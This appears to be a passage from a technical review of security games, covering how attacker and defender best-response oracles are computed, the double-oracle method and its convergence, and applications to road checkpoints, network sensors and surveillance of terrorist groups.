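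### A hard puzzle disguised as a route

Lin and colleagues prove that finding an exact best response to a mixed strategy is NP-hard, even when the strategy is given as an explicit list and the attacker takes a single route. Their proof converts a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into a search for a route. MAX-CUT is like splitting a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams.

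The conversion has three steps:

1. For each person, build a fork in the road with an upper and a lower branch that meet again. Put the forks in a row between the entry point and the target. A route chooses one branch at every fork, so it assigns each person to the upper or the lower team.
2. For each rival pair, create two monitor sets, each with two perfect sensors. One set watches the first person's lower branch and the second person's upper branch, so it misses only routes that put the first person on the upper team and the second on the lower team. The other set does the reverse.
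3. Give all the monitor sets the same probability.

If a route puts two rivals on opposite teams, exactly one of their two monitor sets misses the intruder. If it puts them on the same team, both sets catch him. With *m* rival pairs there are 2*m* monitor sets, so

escape probability = (number of rival pairs on opposite teams) / 2*m*.

The least-watched route therefore gives the best division into teams. If a fast exact oracle existed, it would also solve MAX-CUT quickly.

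With three mutual rivals, there are six monitor sets and eight routes. Any division into two teams separates at most two of the three pairs, so the best routes escape with probability 2/6 = 1/3. Six of the eight routes achieve this, and the two that put everybody on the same team never escape. Yet each branch has a sensor in exactly two of the six monitor sets, so marginal coverage doesn't help the attacker tell good routes from bad ones.

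Three people are easy to divide by hand, but 50 people would give about 10^15 routes. The road network remains very simple, with one entry point, one target and a row of forks, and the defender never uses more than two sensors at once. The difficulty comes entirely from which sensors the defender uses together.

Jain and colleagues had already proved NP-hardness for perfect monitors by converting a different problem, that of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Their proof also needed only one entry point and one target. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026), for example, proves that finding the best pure attack against a fixed mixed defence is also hard in a game about dividing a graph.

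Telecommunications engineers face a closely related problem when several cables share a duct, because one digging accident can cut them all. If each shared risk has a colour, an engineer may want the route with the fewest colours, which *Optimization Problems in Correlated Networks* (2015) reports is NP-hard to find. The attacker's problem has the same form when all monitor sets are perfect and equally likely. Each monitor set is a colour on the links it watches, and the least-watched route has the fewest colours.

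NP-hardness describes the worst case, so some road maps and computer networks may still be easy to search. But unless P = NP, any method that always runs in polynomial time will sometimes miss the best route.

### Proposing routes and checking them

Since evaluating a route is easy, a heuristic oracle can propose a few promising candidates, calculate the exact value of each, and return the best. Lin and colleagues tested two ways of proposing candidates.

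One method is to run the shortest-path search separately against each monitor set, as if the attacker knew that set was in place. The other is to calculate each link's logarithmic weight under every monitor set, average these weights using the sets' probabilities, and take the shortest few paths to each target. This second method ranks routes by the geometric mean of their escape probabilities instead of the ordinary average.

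Each approach can miss the best route. Suppose three separate routes lead to a target and the defender chooses sensor set A or B with equal probability. Route 1 has a strong sensor (detection probability 0.76) only in set B, and route 2 has one only in set A. Route 3 has a weak sensor (0.30) in both sets.

| Route | Escape under set A | Escape under set B | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
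| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3, with a better sensor in set B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Route 1 is the intruder's best route against set A alone, and route 2 is the best against set B alone. Route 3 gives the intruder the best chance overall. Searching with the averaged weights finds it, but searching against each set separately finds only routes 1 and 2.

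Now suppose the defender replaces the weak sensor on route 3 in set B with one that detects 58 percent of intruders. Routes 1 and 2 become the best choices, with an average escape probability of 0.62. But a route's geometric mean drops sharply if the route is very dangerous under one monitor set, so the averaged weights still rank route 3 first. An oracle that takes only one candidate from them would choose route 3 and return 0.56 instead of 0.62.

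Lin and colleagues compared these approaches with a complete search on five kinds of small network: diamond graphs with four and seven nodes, which have controlled alternative routes, and random networks with six, seven and eight nodes. They generated 100 networks of each kind and tested the oracles against mixed strategies from both the simultaneous and the Stackelberg game, which gave 1,000 comparisons. The gap is the expected utility the attacker would lose by using the oracle's route selection instead of a true best response.

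| Source of candidates | Candidates per target from averaged weights | Best response found | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each monitor set separately | None | 53.8% | 0.0151 | 0.254 |
| Averaged weights | 1 | 92.9% | 0.0014 | 0.216 |
| Averaged weights | 4 | 96.4% | 0.0006 | 0.076 |
| Averaged weights | 8 | 98.6% | 0.0003 | 0.076 |
| Both | 1 | 95.0% | 0.0007 | 0.080 |
| Both | 4 | 97.5% | 0.0002 | 0.043 |
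| Both | 8 | 99.2% | 0.00006 | 0.018 |

Planning against each monitor set separately is not enough. Planning with averaged weights works much better, and combining the two methods works better still, because each misses routes that the other finds.

The figure of 99.2 percent gives little evidence about how the combined oracle performs on networks large enough to need a heuristic. The diamond graphs account for 400 of the 1,000 comparisons and have so few routes that eight candidates probably include nearly all of them. All eight misses occurred on the largest networks, where the oracle found a best response in 192 of 200 cases, or 96 percent. Even a network with eight nodes has at most 1,957 routes between any two nodes, so an operator could check them all. Lin and colleagues also ran their method on networks with nine and ten nodes, but without a complete search to compare it with.

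The sizes of the gaps are also hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues don't report how they generated the payoffs. Their sensors always had some chance of missing an intruder. With perfect sensors, a link would get an infinite averaged weight if at least one monitor set in the support watched it. Every link in the two-stage example would then have infinite weight, so the method could not rank the routes.

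### An exact oracle for perfect monitors

Jain and colleagues' oracle for perfect monitors always finds the best route. It solves a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a target worth *T*, the program has a variable γ(*e*) for each link, which is 1 if the route uses the link and 0 otherwise, and a variable *z*(*S*) for each monitor set, which is 1 if that set catches the intruder. The program is:

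maximise *T* × Σ *x*(*S*) × [1 − *z*(*S*)],

subject to two groups of constraints. One group makes the chosen links form a route. Exactly one chosen link leaves the entry point, exactly one enters the target, and at every other node the number of chosen links going in equals the number going out. The other group requires *z*(*S*) ≥ γ(*e*) for every link *e* that *S* watches, so a monitor set counts as catching the intruder if he uses any of its links.

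Only the link variables have to be whole numbers. Making each *z*(*S*) as small as possible improves the objective, so the solver sets *z*(*S*) to 0 if the route avoids all of the set's links and to 1 otherwise. Each monitor set enters the objective only once, which avoids the double counting caused by adding marginals. The oracle solves one such program for each target and keeps the best result.

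The program stays fairly small even when there are far too many routes to list. With 600 links and 100 monitor sets of four checkpoints each, it has 600 whole-number variables, 100 other variables and 400 constraints that link routes to monitor sets. Solving it can still take exponential time. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 nodes and at least 10^12 routes, computing the best mixed strategy for four checkpoints took about nine and a half hours. The attacker oracle and the defender oracle each needed far more time per round than the linear program for the mixed strategy.

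This exact program and the candidate routes of Lin and colleagues suit different problems. The program can certify a defence on a network with hundreds of nodes, but it assumes that a checkpoint stops everyone who passes it. If sensors are unreliable, the chance of escaping a set of monitors is the product of the chances of escaping detection on each link of the route, which the program's linear constraints can't express directly.

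### Using a fast search before an exact one

A defender can get most of a heuristic's speed and keep the exact oracle's certificate that no better route exists. In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) first try a fast search for a better route and call the exact oracle only if that search fails.

Their fast search is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that stores, for each node, the best route found so far and the monitor sets that route has avoided. The weight of the next link is the total probability of the avoided sets that watch it. Each set that detects the intruder is therefore counted only once, so the route's calculated value is correct.

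The search can still discard the start of the best route. Suppose two parallel links lead to a junction and a single link continues to the target. The defender uses monitor set A with probability 0.6 and set B with probability 0.4. Set A watches the lower parallel link and the final link, while set B watches only the upper parallel link. An intruder reaches the junction undetected with probability 0.6 by the upper link and 0.4 by the lower link, so the search keeps only the upper route. But the upper link is unwatched only when set A is in use, and set A then catches him on the final link. The fast search would therefore report that the target is completely safe, even though an intruder on the lower route reaches it undetected with probability 0.4.

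After this failure, the combined method runs the exact oracle, which finds the lower route. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe needed the exact attacker oracle in only 15.81 percent of rounds on random networks with 50 nodes, five targets and three checkpoints. The computation stops only when neither player's exact oracle finds an improvement above a small tolerance, so the final strategy has the same kind of guarantee as one from the slower method.

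### Oracles that learn to attack

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) considers attacks that unfold over many steps in a simulated computer network. Computing an exact best response is intractable in this setting, so the method uses deep reinforcement learning to train an approximate one.

In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025) warn that learned oracles are often inaccurate. They compared a method that repeatedly trains such oracles with two methods that adjust both players' strategies directly, giving each the same number of sampled plays. On road networks with 16 and 64 nodes, the method with learned oracles ended much further from equilibrium. They attribute this to errors in the approximate best responses, which accumulate from round to round.

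Zhuang and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to an exact best response. They use this measure on networks where they can list all the options, with up to 20,029 routes. Their largest test has 10,000 nodes, 31,660 links and too many routes to list. But the defender has only one checkpoint in that test, so the probabilities of meeting it add up along a route, and a shortest-path search that respects their limit of 100 links per route would find the attacker's exact best response. This shortcut would not work if the defender coordinated the placement of several checkpoints.

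## The double-oracle method: adding monitor sets and attacks as they are needed

A linear program can find the defender's best mixed strategy from a complete list of monitor sets and attacks. That list is too long to write out for a large network, but most of it may be unnecessary, because an optimal strategy often mixes only a few monitor sets. The double-oracle method tries to find these few. It starts with one or more strategies for each player, solves the game restricted to those strategies, and then searches the full game for better ones.

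McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed the method in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that has to cross a room while an opponent hides sensors to watch it. It works in any zero-sum game in which each player has an oracle, a procedure that finds a best response.

### One round of the method

Each round has four steps, with payoffs measured as the defender's expected loss:

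1. Solve the restricted game as a linear program. This gives a mixed strategy *x* over the listed monitor sets and a mixture *y* over the listed attacks.
2. Use the attacker oracle to find the most damaging attack in the full game against *x*. The loss it causes is an upper bound.
3. Use the defender oracle to find the monitor set in the full game that loses least against *y*. Its loss is a lower bound.
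4. Add the new attack and the new monitor set to the lists. If both were already there, stop.

The bounds apply to the value of the full game, which is the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee. If she plays *x*, her expected loss is at most the upper bound, whatever the attack. If the attacker plays *y*, her expected loss is at least the lower bound, whatever monitor set she uses. The value therefore lies between the two bounds.

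Bounds from earlier rounds remain valid, so the defender can keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far. If she stops when they are 0.01 apart, the mixed strategy that produced the lowest upper bound loses at most 0.01 more than the best possible strategy.

### Three hosts by hand

Suppose a company has three hosts worth 3, 2 and 1, and one perfect monitor. The defender's list starts with "watch host 1" and the attacker's list starts with "attack host 1".

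| Round | Hosts on the monitoring list | Hosts on the attack list | Defender watches | Attacker attacks | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Host 1 | Host 1 | 0 | 2 | Attack host 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | Host 1 | Host 2 | 0 | 2 | Watch host 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Host 1 with probability 0.6, host 2 with 0.4 | Host 1 with probability 0.4, host 2 with 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Nothing |

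In round 1, the monitor catches the only attack on the list, so the defender's loss in the restricted game is zero. The attacker oracle finds that host 2 is unwatched and worth 2. In round 2, the attacker switches to host 2, and the defender oracle returns a monitor set that covers it.

In round 3, the defender watches host 1 with probability *p* and host 2 otherwise. Her expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) if the attacker chooses host 1 and 2*p* if he chooses host 2. These are equal at *p* = 0.6, where both are 1.2. An attack on host 3 would always succeed, but it would gain the attacker only 1, so the attacker oracle finds no better attack. Against the attacker's mixture, the defender's expected loss is 1.2 if she watches host 1 or host 2 and 2.4 if she watches host 3, so the defender oracle finds no better host to watch. The method stops without adding host 3 to either list.

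### Why it stops at an equilibrium

The method always stops, because each player has finitely many strategies and every round except the last adds at least one. In the worst case, it adds every strategy and solves the original linear program.

When the method stops, the defender's strategy *x* and the attacker's strategy *y* form an equilibrium of the full game. Let *v* be the value of the restricted game in the last round. The defender's strategy *x* loses at most *v* against every listed attack. The attacker oracle searched all attacks for the best response to *x* and returned one already on the list, so *x* loses at most *v* against every attack in the full game. By the same reasoning, every monitor set in the full game loses at least *v* against *y*. The value of the full game is therefore also *v*, and neither player can gain by switching strategies.

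This proof works even when the lists are short. McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, divided into a grid of 135 × 113 cells, with 92 possible sensor placements. Solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. The double-oracle method took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds.

The robot's best response was unusually easy to compute. The robot incurs a penalty for each observed cell it crosses, and these penalties add up along its path. Averaging them over the possible sensor placements gives each cell a single penalty, so Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the exact best response to a mixed strategy. The algorithm can't be used this way when a single detection stops the intruder, which makes each round much slower.

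### Choosing the best monitor set

The defender oracle weights each attack in the attacker's current mixture by its probability times the damage it would do. If monitors never miss, a monitor set prevents a loss equal to the total weight of the attacks it catches. The oracle therefore has to choose *k* locations that together catch as much weight as possible, which is the maximum-coverage problem.

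If each attack passes only one location, the oracle can choose the *k* locations that catch the most weight. When locations catch some of the same attacks, choosing the best *k* is NP-hard. Jain and colleagues proved this for road checkpoints, even with one entry point and one target.

Their program, RUGGED, nevertheless solves the problem exactly, using a mixed-integer linear program. A variable λ(*e*) is 1 if the defender watches link *e* and 0 otherwise, and *z*(*A*) is 1 if she catches attack *A*. With *y*(*A*) as the attack's probability and *v*(*A*) as its damage, the program is:

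maximise Σ *y*(*A*) × *v*(*A*) × *z*(*A*), subject to *z*(*A*) ≤ Σ λ(*e*) over the links of *A*, with Σ λ(*e*) ≤ *k* and every *z*(*A*) ≤ 1.

The limit on *z*(*A*) ensures that an attack that meets two monitors counts only once. *GUARD* (2025), a collection of realistic games for testing algorithms, also uses a mixed-integer defender oracle. Its patrols must travel from a home base to a target, stay there long enough to protect it, and return in time.

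A greedy method is much faster but can miss the best set of locations. It chooses the location that catches the attacks with the most total weight, removes those attacks, and repeats until it has used all the monitors. For example, suppose there are two monitors and six attacks, each of weight 1. Location A catches attacks 1, 2 and 3, location B catches attacks 4, 5 and 6, and location C catches attacks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method starts with C and can then add only one more attack, for a total of five, while A and B together catch all six.

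The greedy method can't do much worse than this. At any stage, there is a gap between the total weight the best *k* locations would catch and the weight the greedy method has caught so far. Adding all *k* of those locations would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best total. The greedy method catches at least 3/4 of the best total with two monitors, and more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, with any number.

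The argument relies on the diminishing returns described earlier and on the defender being able to choose any *k* locations. It doesn't automatically extend to a defender with a budget or a limit on false alarms.

### When an oracle only comes close

An inexact oracle can make the bounds wrong. In round 1 of the example, the attacker's best reply is to attack host 2, for a defender loss of 2. A heuristic that returned host 3 would give an upper bound of 1, which is too low because no strategy can guarantee a loss below 1.2. A heuristic defender oracle may miss the best monitor set and give a lower bound that is too high. Both errors make the bounds look closer together than they are, so the method may stop too early.

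The attacker oracle is the more important one to keep exact. If it is exact, the defender knows how much her final strategy can lose, even if she doesn't know whether a better strategy exists. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe worked out what she can guarantee if she combines an exact attacker oracle with a greedy defender oracle:

final loss ≤ (1 − 1/e) × (best possible loss) + (1/e) × (loss with no monitors).

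The last term is the loss she would suffer if she watched nothing and the attacker played his final mixture. If the best possible loss is 10 and this unprotected loss is 100, the final loss could be as high as 43. Like the guarantee for adding marginals, the bound is weak because it concerns the damage prevented, not the loss that remains.

Other algorithms guarantee approximate solutions when the oracle is only approximate. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) covers games with positive payoffs in which one player has a short list of strategies and the other has an oracle. If the oracle's answer is always within a factor α of the best response, the paper's algorithms can find strategies for both players that are within a factor α of the game's value. For example, if α is 1.1 and the value is 1.2,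 the player who wants a low payoff can keep it to at most 1.32.

They prove this with the ellipsoid algorithm, which they consider too slow in practice, and also give a faster method based on multiplicative weights. The greedy defender oracle doesn't meet their condition if payoffs are losses. In the example with six attacks, the greedy monitor set loses 1 and the best set loses 0, so the greedy loss isn't within any factor α of the best.

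*Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017) avoids the hard attacker oracle. Its algorithm optimises the probability of watching each link as if the defender decided about each link independently, which makes the attacker's best route easy to find. It then converts these probabilities into monitor sets of the permitted size. The result is worth at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40 percent, of the best possible value, apart from a small error that the user can choose.

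However, the defender in Wilder's network game receives a target's value when she intercepts an attack on it and 0 when the attack succeeds. Maximising this payoff is the same as minimising her loss if all targets are equally valuable, but otherwise it can lead to a very different strategy. With a database server worth 3, a print server worth 1 and one monitor, she would watch the database server only a quarter of the time. Her expected loss from an attack on it would be 2.25, three times the smallest expected loss she could guarantee.

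### From southern Mumbai to the whole city

RUGGED uses exact oracles for both players, so its answers are optimal, but it slows down quickly as the defender gets more checkpoints. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe reduced the running time with SNARES, a program that uses the fast route search from the previous section for the attacker and the greedy method for the defender, and calls the exact oracles only when these fail.

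SNARES also starts from better lists. It takes the most valuable target and finds a minimum cut between it and the entry points. It draws some monitor sets from this cut and adds a short route that avoids each of them. Both programs ran on the same maps of southern Mumbai, with these times in seconds:

| Checkpoints | RUGGED, 45 nodes | SNARES, 45 nodes | RUGGED, 129 nodes | SNARES, 129 nodes | RUGGED, 252 nodes | SNARES, 252 nodes |
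|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 6.63 | 2.23 | 17.19 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 6.43 | 2.62 | 32.55 | 2.99 | 626.25 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 22.58 | 7.53 | 486.48 | 10.99 | 2,014.14 | 16.19 |
| 4 | 33.42 | 7.71 | 3,140.23 | 21.06 | 34,344.70 | 30.77 |

The RUGGED times are those published in 2011, so the two programs may have run on different computers, but that could not explain a more than thousandfold difference on the largest problem.

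Most of the improvement comes from the fast searches. On random networks with 50 nodes, five targets and three checkpoints, RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. The minimum-cut start reduced this to 77 seconds, while the fast searches alone reduced it to 4.5 seconds. With the greedy method, SNARES needed the exact defender oracle in only 1.69 percent of rounds. Starting RUGGED with randomly chosen monitor sets increased its time to 435 seconds, because a longer list of sets makes each round slower.

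SNARES could also solve the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 nodes and 20,416 links. With three entry points, it took the following times in seconds:

| Targets | 1 checkpoint | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 15 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.23 | 1,209.37 | 27.26 | 12.64 |
| 8 | 27.12 | 7,289.03 | 129.51 | 101.09 |

Solving the game took far longer with five checkpoints than with one or 15. The defender has few options with one checkpoint, and if she had enough to block every route, a single monitor set would solve the game. The hardest problems lie in between, where she has to combine many monitor sets that each block only some of the routes. A police force therefore can't predict the computation time from the size of the map alone.

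These times apply to checkpoints that stop everyone who passes. The tests used arbitrary entry points and targets on the city map, so real locations might be easier or harder.

### How many rounds it may take

The defender can often save time by accepting a small error. On a fully connected network with 50 nodes and two checkpoints, Jain and colleagues found that RUGGED needed about 310 rounds to find the optimal strategy. After about 210 rounds, the bounds were within 10 of each other, which is 1 percent of the highest possible target value.

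Some games need many rounds because the optimal strategy gives positive probability to many monitor sets. Suppose a defender has one monitor and 1,000 equally valuable hosts. Her only optimal strategy is to watch each host with probability 1/1,000. The method adds at most one monitor set per round, so it needs about 1,000 rounds.

In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) study a game with the same structure, in which one player chooses a string of *k* bits and the other tries to guess it. This is like hiding among 2^*k* equal hosts from a single monitor. The number of rounds needed to reach an exact equilibrium grows exponentially with *k*. An approximate equilibrium takes far fewer rounds, because after 2*t* rounds neither player can gain more than about 1/*t* by switching strategies.

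They also found games in which even a good approximation takes exponentially many rounds. In one, both players choose a number and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the largest number allowed. But a best response is never more than one above the largest number already listed, so the lists grow upwards one number at a time. If the players choose among all 20-bit numbers and start at random, the method needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Each player's equilibrium strategy here is a single number, so a small support doesn't guarantee a fast solution.

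These examples are not road networks. Zhang and Sandholm note that the method usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in very large games. But no general theorem guarantees this, so an operator should check the bounds during the computation instead of relying on a fixed number of rounds.

### Why general-sum games are harder to certify

In a zero-sum game, both oracles provide bounds on the value of the game. In a general-sum game, the attacker's best response may not be the worst attack for the defender. The defender may even want the attacker to choose an attack that is missing from the list.

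The earlier network with two gateways and a decoy shows how the method can stop too soon. The defender can watch gateway A, which carries traffic for the decoy and host 2, or gateway B, which carries traffic for two hosts of little interest to the attacker. Suppose the lists contain only "watch gateway A" and "attack host 2", a pair that gives the defender a payoff of −2.

When the defender watches gateway A, the attacker gets 3 from host 2, 2 from the decoy and at most 1 elsewhere, so host 2 is his best attack. If he attacks host 2, the defender would get −3 by watching gateway B, so she has no better monitor set and neither oracle adds anything. Yet she could get 9.5 by committing to watch each gateway half of the time, if the attacker broke the tie in favour of the decoy.

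The method has found a Nash equilibrium but not a Stackelberg equilibrium. Lin and colleagues prove that two exact oracles can, in general, certify only a Nash equilibrium. To certify a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender must also consider every attack she might want to induce and check the linear program for each one against all her monitor sets.

Their own method, RGR, gives up this certificate and searches for good strategies. In each round it solves the restricted game with one linear program per listed attack, as described earlier. It then looks for new monitor sets using a score:

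score(*S*) = *U*(*S*, *A*) + Σ η(*A*′) × [*V*(*S*, *A*) − *V*(*S*, *A*′)].

Here *A* is the attack that the current solution induces, *U* and *V* are the defender's and attacker's utilities, and the sum runs over the other listed attacks. The multiplier η(*A*′) measures how much the defender would gain from slightly relaxing the requirement that *A* be at least as attractive to the attacker as *A*′. A monitor set can therefore score well either by raising the defender's utility directly or by making *A* more attractive to the attacker relative to the other listed attacks. If its score exceeds the defender's current payoff, adding it may improve the solution.

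In the earlier two-host game with separate payoffs, the defender watches host 1 two thirds of the time and gets −1/3, and the multiplier for host 2 is 1/3. Suppose she could also deploy a device that monitors both hosts but detects only 60 percent of attacks. If she used only the device, the attacker would get 0.8 from host 1 and 0.4 from host 2, so he would attack host 1 and she would get −0.4, which is worse than −1/3. But the device's score is −0.4 + (0.8 − 0.4)/3, or about −0.27, which is above −1/3. If she uses it 5/7 of the time and watches only host 1 the rest of the time, her payoff rises to −2/7, or about −0.29.

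RGR uses a local search called RADAR to look for high-scoring deployments. RADAR starts with the strongest sensor on every link and downgrades sensors until the deployment is within all the limits. It then tries upgrades and swaps. To find attacks, RGR uses the candidate routes described in the previous section. It stops when it finds nothing to add or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Lin and colleagues tested RADAR separately on 3,500 problems in which the defender chose one fixed deployment that the attacker could see. Its deployments fell short of the best one by an average of 3.64 percent of the defender's payoff range, compared with 42.85 percent for a greedy method that added or upgraded one sensor at a time. Greedy choices work well against a fixed mixture of attacks, but here the attacker could change his route after each addition. If two parallel links lead to a target,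 a sensor on one achieves nothing because the attacker takes the other, so a greedy method may never add the second sensor.

A test of the complete method compared RGR with full enumeration in 500 Stackelberg games on networks with four to eight nodes. The defender's payoff differed by 0.433 percent of its range on average and by at most 4.34 percent. The average difference was largest on the four-node networks, at 2.058 percent, even though RGR found the attacker's best routes there almost exactly. Finding good routes is therefore not enough if the method overlooks a useful monitor set or an attack worth inducing. These results are promising for small sites but can't show how well the method would work on a city's roads.

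### Best responses learned in simulation

In some models, a strategy is a policy for acting over many steps instead of a single monitor set or route. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, by Lanier and Vorobeychik (February 2026), uses a simulator in which an attacker exploits devices while a defender reconfigures them. Each round of the double-oracle method trains a neural network to play well against the opponent's current mixture and adds the trained policy to the list.

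Choosing among thousands of devices at every step makes this training slow. Their method, MetaDOAR, therefore learns to score the devices and lets the policy act only on the highest-scoring ones. The number it keeps grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so with the standard setting it keeps four out of 10,000. It also saves its estimates of how good an action is and reuses them in similar situations.

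Lanier and Vorobeychik compared MetaDOAR with six baselines. One was DOAR, the same method without the device selection, and the others included standard algorithms for training several agents at once. They report the average player utility per device:

| Devices | DOAR | Best of the other five baselines | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
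| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR has the highest figure at every size, but each figure comes from only two training runs. With ten devices, the margins of error are more than ±20, so its lead there means little. The measure is also hard to interpret. The model is zero-sum, so an average of the attacker's and defender's utilities should be zero, but all of MetaDOAR's figures are positive. A high average is also not evidence that either player would gain little by switching strategies, which is what an equilibrium requires.

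The largest test had 20,000 devices, but it measured only memory use and the time needed to choose an action. Some of the baselines ran out of memory at this size. No payoffs are available for this test, so it shows that the software can handle such a network but not that it finds a good defence.

Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a bound on the loss from ignoring most devices. If a player loses at most Δ at any one step by ignoring them, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the model discounts each later step. Their experiments use γ = 0.99, so a loss of 0.01 per step could add up to 1. The proof assumes that the policy makes the best possible choice among the remaining devices. It doesn't cover errors from imperfect training or from reusing old estimates, and Δ is unknown in a large network.

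With learned oracles, the defender therefore loses the certificate that exact oracles provide. In a test with 1,000 devices, the average payoff levelled off after about three rounds. The players may have been close to equilibrium, or training may have stopped finding better attacks. To tell the difference, the defender would need a stronger attacker than the one she trained against, or an exact upper bound on what any attacker could achieve.

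## Attacker oracles for coordinated groups, spreading malware, packets and stolen data

Instead of following a route to a target, an attacker may recruit a group of people, release malware that spreads by itself, send malicious packets from several computers at once, or smuggle stolen data out through machines he has taken over. The defender can still build up her strategy from a short list of monitor sets and attacks, but each kind of attack needs its own attacker oracle.

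### Recruiting a connected group

French domestic intelligence already knew the three gunmen who attacked Paris in January 2015. According to Wang and colleagues, it needed more than ten people to watch one suspect around the clock, and it had enough staff for only a fifth of its suspects. But the gunmen had to communicate to coordinate, so watching one might have exposed all three.

The plot in the game of Wang and colleagues fails if the agency is watching any member of the connected group that the attacker recruits. Each suspect *v* has a capability value τ(*v*), which reflects his money, access to weapons and skills. If a group *A* succeeds, it causes damage

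*P*(*A*) = Σ τ(*v*) + δ × Σ [τ(*u*) + τ(*v*)],

where the sum of single values runs over the members of the group and the sum of pairs runs over the links between them. The number δ sets the size of the bonus for each link. It is 0.1 in their tests, so a link between suspects worth 2 and 3 adds 0.5 to the damage. The attacker's expected utility is *P*(*A*) times the probability that the agency is watching nobody in the group.

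An extra recruit adds damage but increases the risk of exposure. For example, suppose three suspects, A, B and C, are worth 2, 3 and 4. B knows A and C, who don't know each other. The agency can watch one person at a time, and it watches A, B and C with probabilities 1/13, 5/13 and 7/13.

| Group | Damage | Probability of escaping surveillance | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12/13 | 1.85 |
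| B | 3 | 8/13 | 1.85 |
| C | 4 | 6/13 | 1.85 |
| A and B | 5.5 | 7/13 | 2.96 |
| B and C | 7.7 | 1/13 | 0.59 |
| A, B and C | 10.2 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with this strategy, which is the agency's best against people who act alone. The attacker oracle then finds that A and B are more dangerous together than any one suspect alone. The more the agency watches C, the safer it is for an attacker to recruit A and B. The agency therefore does best to watch C about 42 percent of the time instead of 54 percent, which lowers its expected loss from 2.96 to 2.32.

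The exact oracle is a mixed-integer linear program with a yes-or-no variable for each suspect. For each monitor set in the agency's mixed strategy, another variable represents the attacker's payoff. This payoff can't exceed the group's damage, and it must be 0 if the group includes anyone in that monitor set. The program maximises the average of these payoffs, weighted by each monitor set's probability.

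It also has to make sure that the group is connected. To do this, it sends one unit of an imaginary flow from the lowest-numbered recruit to each of the others. The flow may use only links inside the group, so a disconnected group violates the constraints.

Finding the best group is NP-hard, even without the bonus for links, because the attacker may need intermediaries to connect its members. If the most capable suspects know one another only through couriers, and each courier adds a risk of exposure but no capability, the attacker wants the fewest couriers who can connect everyone. Choosing them is a version of the set-cover problem.

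Like SNARES, the method of Wang and colleagues runs a faster search before the exact program. This local search starts with one suspect and adds whichever neighbour of the group raises the attacker's expected utility most. If no addition helps, it tries removing a member without disconnecting the group. If that doesn't help either, it jumps to a random group that differs by up to three people and searches again. The starting suspect always stays in the group, so the method repeats the search from every suspect. In the example, a search from A or B finds the pair, while a search from C finds nothing better than C alone.

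They tested the method on random trees, random graphs and scale-free networks, in which a few people have many links, and let the agency watch a fifth of the suspects. A linear program that included every possible group and monitor set ran out of memory at about 20 suspects, while the double-oracle method handled 100 suspects on sparse networks and 60 on denser ones.

They compared the computed strategy with six baselines, which ranked suspects by number of links, capability or Shapley value (a person's average contribution to the groups he could join). For each ranking, one baseline always watched the people at the top, and the other chose people at random in proportion to their scores. All six did much worse than the computed strategy, and the gap widened as the networks grew. The randomised baselines did much better than the fixed ones. Leaving out both exact oracles hardly changed the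 results.

The computed strategy also stayed close to optimal on 20-person networks when the agency's estimates of capability were wrong by up to 30 percent. It was also tested on a network of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 and on one of 37 people that included their accomplices. There it beat the rankings by the largest margin when the agency could watch only a few people. However, those networks date from 2002, when investigators already knew who had taken part, and an agency trying to prevent an attack has a much less certain map of the network.

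Wang and colleagues argue that their method is fast enough for France, where more than 100 people had returned from fighting in Iraq and Syria. Their model assumes that the attacker never learns whom the agency is watching, and that surveillance of a recruit always exposes the plot. The Paris case fits these assumptions less well. France watched two of the gunmen, the Kouachi brothers, for more than two years. The brothers knew about the surveillance, avoided suspicious activity, and attacked after it ended.

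### Malware that spreads at random

An attacker who releases a worm chooses where it starts but doesn't control where it spreads. Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, spread through USB drives and local networks and had to stay hidden until it reached its target. *Monitoring stealthy diffusion* (Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues, 2017) models attacks of this kind.

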